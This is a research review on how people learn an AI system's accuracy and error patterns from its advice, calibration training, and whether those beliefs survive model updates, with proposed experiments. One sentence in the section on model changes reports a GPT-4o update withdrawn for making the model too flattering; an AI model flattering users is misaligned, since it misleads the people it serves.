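
In many jobs, people repeatedly see an AI's advice without learning whether it was right. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, with 377 people and 160 photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever produces the AI's advice.) Participants stated the probability that the person in the photograph was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their answer. One of their answers, chosen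 at random, gave them a chance of a $6 bonus under the binarized scoring rule. The researchers didn't explain the rule beforehand, as Danz and colleagues advise.

The AI classified 76% of the faces correctly. If we count an answer above 50% as a vote for "over 21", participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. They would have done better by always copying the AI, but they left 79% of their answers unchanged.

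| Stated chance that the person was over 21 | AI's verdict | Average change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | Over 21 | From 2.5% to 31.8% |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | Up about 8 points |
| 90% or more | Over 21 | Less than 1 point |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | From 97.6% to 77.6% |

The AI classified 82.5% of the people who were over 21 as "over 21", along with 30% of those who weren't. By Bayes' rule, an "over 21" classification should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75. A participant who starts at 45% should move to 69%, and one who starts at 2.5% should move only to 6.6%. Participants moved too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain.

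This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's and that her 2.5% estimate is sound. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who are right 62% of the time have little reason to be so certain. A large change after a contradiction may be a sensible correction for overconfidence.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the average changes better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. If the AI agrees with a person, she keeps her answer. If it disagrees, her new answer is

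0.44 × her old answer + 0.56 × 50%.

For example, someone who said 10% moves to about 32% when the AI says "over 21". But the Bayesian rule describes the average better than it describes individuals. A more flexible version of the rule, fitted to each participant, fit better than the Bayesian one for 62% of them.

Accuracy showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds, and people responded to the advice in much the same way in both halves of the experiment. They showed some sign of losing patience with the AI. After rejecting advice that contradicted a near-certain answer, they revised their next answer 11% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. But this difference almost disappeared when the researchers took into account that some people rarely revise their answers.

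Participants never found out anyone's true age, so they couldn't have learned much about the AI's reliability from experience. The researchers therefore gave half of them information about that reliability, including the AI's overall accuracy of 76%.

| | With information | Without information |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the AI's accuracy (truth: 76%) | 68% | 67% |
| Average size of the error in that estimate | 14 points | 18 points |
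| Share of final answers on the right side of 50% | 66.3% | 66.1% |

Information made individual estimates somewhat more accurate but barely changed the average. Surprisingly, people who had read the right answer still missed it by 14 points. They gave these estimates after 160 rounds and without payment, so some may have forgotten the figure or not bothered to recall it. The information had almost no effect on how people used the advice.

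Instruction of this kind can improve people's beliefs about how often a system errs, but it can't help them tell which verdicts to doubt, because a single accuracy figure applies equally to every face. For that, they would need to hear which kinds of faces the AI gets wrong. The longer video about the writing assistant left out similar information. Seeing a system's output isn't enough either, since people who chatted with a bot for ten minutes rated its traits no more accurately.

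### Feedback on one's own judgment

In the second part of their experiment, Herold and colleagues told some participants that they had judged the records well and others that they had judged them badly. The researchers randomly assigned people to records on which the most common answer had turned out either right or wrong, so the feedback was true but chance decided who received good or bad news. Participants then chose an AI or a human forecaster for a final round. The effect of the feedback on reliance did not detectably differ between AI and human forecasters. The final choice measured which source people preferred, so it doesn't show whether the feedback made their beliefs more accurate.

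Evidence on calibration comes mainly from training people to judge probabilities about the world, not about AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reviews this work. It cites research by Baranski and Petrusic and by Martin and Mandel in which neither outcome feedback nor scoring people with proper scoring rules improved calibration. The successful programs that dominate the field, including early ones by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, combine expert instruction with feedback on each person's own record. They often take several sessions, and the trainers may need 100 or more judgments from a person before they can tell her how miscalibrated she is.

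Individual outcomes rarely show whether "90%" should have been "80%", so someone has to collect them and count how many answers were right. Suppose a person says "90%" about 20 answers and 16 turn out to be right. She may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly about 13% of the time. If she says it about 100 answers and 80 are right, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly only about 0.2% of the time.

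This is consistent with the quick learning in the trivia experiment, where participants had to learn only their partner's usual score and each round of feedback measured it directly. Someone learning calibration has to get every level of confidence right, and a single outcome doesn't directly measure any of them.

The same paper describes an experiment in which people learned calibration by seeing an AI's probabilities. In it, 300 novices estimated how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and saw the right answer after each. They then practiced with an AI's prediction shown after every judgment, and finally judged new images without AI or feedback. A better Brier score in this last part raised their chance of a $4 bonus.

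Three groups saw predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate system. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "not blast".

| | Original, cautious probabilities | Corrected probabilities | Labels only |
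|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability term before the AI (lower is better) | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Reliability term in the final test | 0.041 | Little change | Little change |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.8 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious probabilities improved calibration. At the start, when people in this group said "90%", the cell was a blast about 68% of the time, according to the researchers' fitted curve. By the final test, this had risen to about 77%, so participants were still overconfident, but much less so.

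Their discrimination improved slightly too, though not clearly more than in the other groups. They seem mostly to have learned to give less extreme answers in general, rather than to recognize which cells were hard to judge. An organization that recorded a supervisor's predictions could make much the same correction without training her, by treating her "90%" as "68%".

It makes sense that the corrected probabilities failed. A very accurate and well-calibrated AI is nearly certain most of the time, so its probabilities look much like plain right answers, which don't teach calibration. Such high probabilities may even encourage overconfidence. The paper cites work by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence moved toward the average confidence of an AI they had worked with, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident.

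These participants were judging cells rather than predicting what an AI would do. A supervisor who is too sure that a system's answers are right might learn to be more cautious in the same way, but someone would have to test that.

### What a convincing test would need

Such a test should start with a control group that makes the same predictions and gets no feedback. All three groups in the blood-cell experiment became more accurate, so a study with only one of them could have credited the AI's display with gains that had come from practice. Other groups could then receive different kinds of feedback:

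- the AI's results only on tasks they chose to give it,
- its results on every task,
- its results on every task, plus a chart of their own calibration,
- a description of the kinds of tasks it gets wrong.

Comparing the first two would show how much harm comes from seeing only the results of one's own choices. The 60-round experiment couldn't measure this because all its participants were restricted in this way.

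The final predictions should be about held-out tasks, which nobody saw during training. Otherwise, a person could do well by remembering that the AI failed a particular question about fractions, without knowing whether it will fail the next one. Some held-out tasks should resemble the training tasks and others should differ, to show how broadly people can apply what they learned. The researchers should give no feedback at this stage and should keep the AI system unchanged throughout.

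Participants should make one set of predictions immediately and another perhaps two weeks later. The 60-round experiment took about 15 minutes and the one with faces about 40, so neither shows what people would remember at work the following month. To measure individual calibration, researchers would also need at least 100 predictions from each person in each test.

The researchers should report calibration and discrimination separately, and compare both with the scores of a forecaster who always states the AI's average success rate. If only calibration improves, the training has taught people the average or made them more cautious. If the trained group's discrimination on held-out tasks is better than the control group's, and remains better after the delay, the trained group has learned something about where the AI fails.

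## Do accurate beliefs survive a new model version?

A person who has learned where an AI system fails can lose the benefit of that knowledge when the developer replaces the model. In the best-known experiment on this problem, workers did worse with a more accurate replacement than they would have with the old system, because the replacement failed in cases where the old system had been reliable. Later studies have examined whether users notice an update and how they feel about it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the same people's predictions of a language model's behavior both before and after the model was replaced.

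### When a better system makes a worse team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) raised the problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is 98% accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make wrong decisions about the patients for whom she trusts the system most.

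The researchers tested this with Marvin and the factory game. Participants again earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for overriding. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds. An update then raised its accuracy to 85% for the remaining 75.

For some workers, the update only removed errors. A Marvin that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly, and they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their earnings dropped after the update, then leveled off as they learned the new rule for when Marvin failed. In both groups, the new rules involved three features instead of two, so the extra complexity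 can't explain why one group gained and the other lost.

The payoffs made this result fairly likely. A worker who knew Marvin's errors perfectly earned an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and could earn at most 3.4 cents after it. Over 75 rounds, she could therefore gain at most 15 cents from the update, while accepting one new error lost her 16 cents. With a larger improvement or a smaller penalty, she might have come out ahead. The experiment shows that a better system can make a team worse, but not how often this happens.

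### Counting the new errors

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates meet this standard fully, so they define a *compatibility score*:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but the new one gets 8 of those 80 wrong. Both versions are right on 72 cases, so C = 72/80, or 0.90. The new version also corrects 18 of the 20 old errors.

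With Marvin's payoffs, three people would earn the following amounts over the 100 cases.

| Strategy | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 cents | 200 cents |
| Override the 20 cases the old version got wrong | 320 cents | 160 cents |
| Override exactly the cases the current version gets wrong | 320 cents | 360 cents |

The person who studied the old version and keeps using what she learned earns half as much with the new version, although it makes half as many errors. She earns less than someone who knows nothing about the system's errors and accepts all of its output.

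A score of 0.90 is what we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated, since the new version fails on 10% of the cases the old one got right and 10% of those the old one got wrong. With ten errors, the new version would score at least 70/80, or 0.875, even if all ten were on cases the old version got right. The score therefore means little without comparing it to the new version's overall accuracy.

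Bansal and colleagues also measured the compatibility of ordinary machine-learning classifiers. They trained classifiers to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. The original classifiers were trained on 200 examples and their replacements on 5,000. The replacements were better at all three tasks, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

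The lowest score seems inconsistent with the formula. If an old classifier is right 70% of the time and its replacement is wrong on 60% of those cases, the replacement can be right at most 58% of the time, even if it corrects every old error. Yet the replacement with this score had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the old classifier. According to the paper, the score is also 0 if all the errors are new. That is true of the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, but not of the formula. The published scores may use that share instead, which would give 2/10, or 0.20, for the update in the example above.

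Developers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train the new version. Training normally penalizes a model for each wrong answer. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty, λ times the usual one, for errors on cases that the old version got right. With λ = 1, such errors count double. Compatibility could be improved a good deal with little loss of accuracy, but raising it to a high level reduced accuracy more noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, since a new error does no harm to someone who would have checked that case anyway.

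### Two ways for a belief to go stale

A belief about a system's overall success rate becomes outdated when that rate changes. Suppose a person believes that a model is right 80% of the time, and the true rate is 82%. The error adds (0.80 − 0.82)², or 0.0004, to her expected Brier score. If a new version is right 97% of the time and she still says 80%, the error adds (0.80 − 0.97)², or about 0.029, which is about 72 times as much.

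Her total Brier score would still improve, from 0.148 to 0.058, because a model that is nearly always right is easier to predict. But someone who knew the new success rate would score 0.029, so half of her new score comes from her outdated belief. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that she had become a better forecaster.

Whether this matters in practice depends on her threshold for checking. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes 100 minutes, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. She was right to check the old version's answers, which were wrong 18% of the time. The new version's answers are wrong 3% of the time, so if she keeps checking, she spends ten minutes on each answer to save an average of three, a net loss of seven.

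A belief can also become outdated when the pattern of errors changes but overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old version gets 95% of algebra questions and 65% of geometry questions right, and the new version does the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both versions are right 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Brier score, old version | Brier score, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for algebra, 65% for geometry | 0.1375 | 0.2275 |
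| 80% for everything | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The detailed forecast was better than the simple one before the update and is much worse after it. An experiment that asked only for overall accuracy would not detect the change, since the right answer is 80% both times. Murphy's resolution term does not reflect it either, because the detailed forecast still separates algebra from geometry, though it now has them the wrong way round. This error raises the reliability term from 0 to 0.09.

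Users often can't tell which kind of change has happened. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this *update opacity*, meaning that people can't understand how or why an update has changed what a system does. He describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The later diagnosis isn't guaranteed to be the correct one. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, a doctor's belief about the system may also be accurate at one hospital and wrong at the other on the same day.

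### How much versions differ

New model versions usually perform better than earlier ones. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models short tasks typical of online experiments, such as counting zeros. GPT-5.4 did 21% better than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 22% better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But a newer model version isn't always better at a particular task. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive releases of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two older releases matched the sign of the human result for 13 of 14 pairs of survey measures, while the newest matched it for only 10. Fourteen pairs are too few to rank the releases with confidence, but the result is a good reason to test a new version before assuming it has improved.

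Lijo's model of checking suggests that missing that an AI has got worse usually does more harm than missing that it has improved. Qi and Wang add that correcting workers' beliefs is especially valuable when workers overestimate the AI. When workers underestimate it, their extra care can even benefit the firm, because the firm pays for the AI and each worker then uses it on fewer projects.

Models also behave differently, even when they are equally competent. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models play several economic games 100 times each. In the bomb risk game, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earning more for each one but losing everything if one of them contains the bomb. The table compares three of the models with human players.

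| Decision | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given away in the dictator game | More (always half) | More | More |
| Smallest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | Lower (always $1) | No clear difference | Lower |
| Contribution to a shared fund | No clear difference | More (always half) | Less |
| Caution in the bomb risk game | More cautious | Less cautious | Less cautious |

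GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both got perfect scores on a separate test of whether each model's choices between gambles were consistent. A person who switched from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3 because the two were equally rational could still be badly wrong about how much risk DeepSeek-V3 would take.

Like rival models, successive versions from one company can behave differently. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) ran its experiments in mid-2024 and repeated them in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. The newer models rated algorithms above human experts more often than the old ones had, and they were better at betting on whichever of the two had the stronger record.

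A model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in spring 2025 and withdrew an April update because it made the model too flattering. A user who knew in March how much GPT-4o flattered people could have been wrong in April and right again in May. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

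### What people notice when a model changes

People can notice a change in a system's accuracy when they see its results. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants watched a system whose accuracy rose, stayed constant or fell over several rounds. Their ratings of how it had changed were highest when accuracy rose, lower when it stayed constant and lowest when it fell.

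Model changes are harder to notice in a realistic task when nobody announces them. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people to identify faces in historical photographs using a face-recognition search. Each of eight searches used a 2017 or 2021 model, chosen at random. Participants couldn't reliably tell the models apart and did no better with the newer one. People who don't notice an update have no reason to revise their beliefs about the system.

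*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) is the study that comes closest to scoring beliefs about an update. Its 280 participants corrected the moves of a simple game-playing agent that collects colored balls and avoids lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent. Most participants saw the old and new versions play side by side and chose which to keep, after being warned that an update could make the agent worse.

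One group saw both versions on the board where they had just made their corrections. When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Another group saw the board on which the two versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

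Solomon and colleagues attribute the harmful choices to an assumption that updates are improvements. Participants may also have generalized from too little evidence, since some updates helped on the corrected board but did harm elsewhere, and people who saw only that board judged the versions well on it. Either way, showing users where two versions differ seems more useful than showing them a typical example. But participants only chose between two versions and didn't state any probabilities, so the experiment can't show how accurate their expectations of each version were.

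Studies of real language model releases have measured users' opinions rather than how accurately they predict the model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed Reddit posts from before and after major releases. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 points. Users complained of inconsistent behavior and broken writing and coding routines, as one would expect if their beliefs about the model were out of date. They also complained about losing a familiar companion, which people could regret even if they predicted the new model's behavior perfectly.

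After the release of GPT-4o, the share of posts about unmet expectations rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise for any theme in the study. Most of the disappointment was about features that OpenAI had demonstrated but not yet released, such as real-time voice. These users' expectations came from a product launch rather than from experience with the previous model.

The people posting before and after each release also weren't necessarily the same. Posts that mentioned only a DeepSeek model rose from 119 to 2,253 around the release of DeepSeek R1, so much of the change in tone may reflect new users. Wu's study of 61,846 posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o covers only posts with the campaign's hashtag, so it leaves out users who adapted without complaint.

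### Which findings should carry over

The error in a prediction depends on both the person's belief and the model's behavior. A new version changes the behavior at once, but the way people form beliefs may stay the same for years. Participants in a study by He and colleagues predicted on average that GPT-4o would give away 32 of 100 tokens, and it gave away 49, an error of 17. If a later version gave away 35 and people's predictions didn't change, the error would shrink to 3, but self-projection would be as strong as before, because generous people would still predict larger gifts than selfish people did.

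Likewise, people may go on expecting AI to struggle with math questions that humans find hard, but how much this misleads them depends on how closely the current model's errors match what humans find hard. The ranking of models in Vafa and colleagues' simulation of high-stakes mistakes is even less likely to last, because it depends on exactly which questions each model gets wrong.

These habits may not be permanent. Presenting the AI as a "black box" reduced over-adoption, and Anthis and colleagues found little sign in 2026 that people judge an AI's failures by human standards. Most people who predicted ChatGPT's mathematics answers in 2023 were new to such systems, and more experienced users might rely less on how hard a problem is for humans.

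Evidence on feedback suggests that people who see the results should correct a stale belief about the level within a few dozen tasks. Long experience with the old version could slow the correction. Suppose a person has seen the old version solve 80 of 100 tasks, and the new one solves 19 of the next 20. If she gives all 120 results equal weight, her estimate rises only to 82.5%. If she gives the 100 old results the weight of only ten, it rises to 90%. The best discount depends on how much versions usually differ, which few users can know. Stale beliefs about the pattern should last longer, since people took longer to learn patterns and often didn't learn them at all.

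### A test of transfer

To find out what carries over, researchers would need the same people to predict two versions on the same tasks. They could do it as follows:

1. Choose two dated versions of a model, A and B, and run each of them 100 times on every task, with the same prompt and settings.
2. Pick 100 test tasks, including some on which A does much better than B and some on which B does much better than A. Keep other tasks for practice.
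3. Ask participants for the probability that A will succeed on each test task. Show them A's results on the practice tasks, then ask about the test tasks again.
4. Tell them that B has replaced A, and ask for predictions of B on the test tasks before they see any of its work.
5. Show them B's results on the practice tasks and ask about the test tasks one last time.

Participants should never see the results on the test tasks, and the four rounds of predictions should take place on different days so that people don't just repeat their answers. The prompt has to stay fixed because changing it can alter a model's behavior as much as an update does. When Wang and colleagues replaced open questions with multiple choice, the models' decisions changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons.

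Researchers could add a group of newcomers who predict only B, to learn whether experience with A helps or hurts. They could have another group move from B to A, to separate the effect of the new version from the effect of practice. They could also test whether people assume that updates are improvements by telling a further group that the model may or may not have changed, and keeping A for half of them. This involves no deception, which experimental economists try to avoid.

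For each test task, let a be A's success rate, b be B's, and q the probability a person gives for B. The researchers can then fit

q = k + w₁a + w₂b.

Someone who knows B perfectly has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. These values are reversed for someone who still predicts the old version, and who would therefore say 90% for a task that A solves 90% of the time and B solves 40% of the time. Before people see B's results, it is sensible for them to put some weight on a, because versions of a model usually share some errors. If w₁ is still large after feedback, their beliefs about the pattern are stale. If only k is wrong, they have learned the pattern but misjudge the level. The method can't separate these mistakes unless the test includes enough tasks on which A and B differ.

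The researchers should also report how far people's squared errors exceed what luck would produce. With 100 runs and a true success rate of 80%, luck alone adds 0.0016 to the squared error. That is four times the 0.0004 error from predicting 80% when the true rate is 82%, so the researchers would have to subtract the part due to luck to detect small mistakes.

Some test items should be choices without right answers, such as how much to give a stranger. If participants also make these choices themselves, researchers can measure self-projection separately for each version and see whether it stays constant while the size of the error changes.

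Companies withdraw old versions, which makes testing difficult. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and removed the matching developer version four days later. According to Wu, the last dated version still available is from November 2024, and OpenAI has released none matching the later GPT-4o that most people had been using. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording every answer while both versions are available, since participants can predict recorded answers even after a model is gone. But a test that lets participants chat with the model would have to finish before the company retires it.
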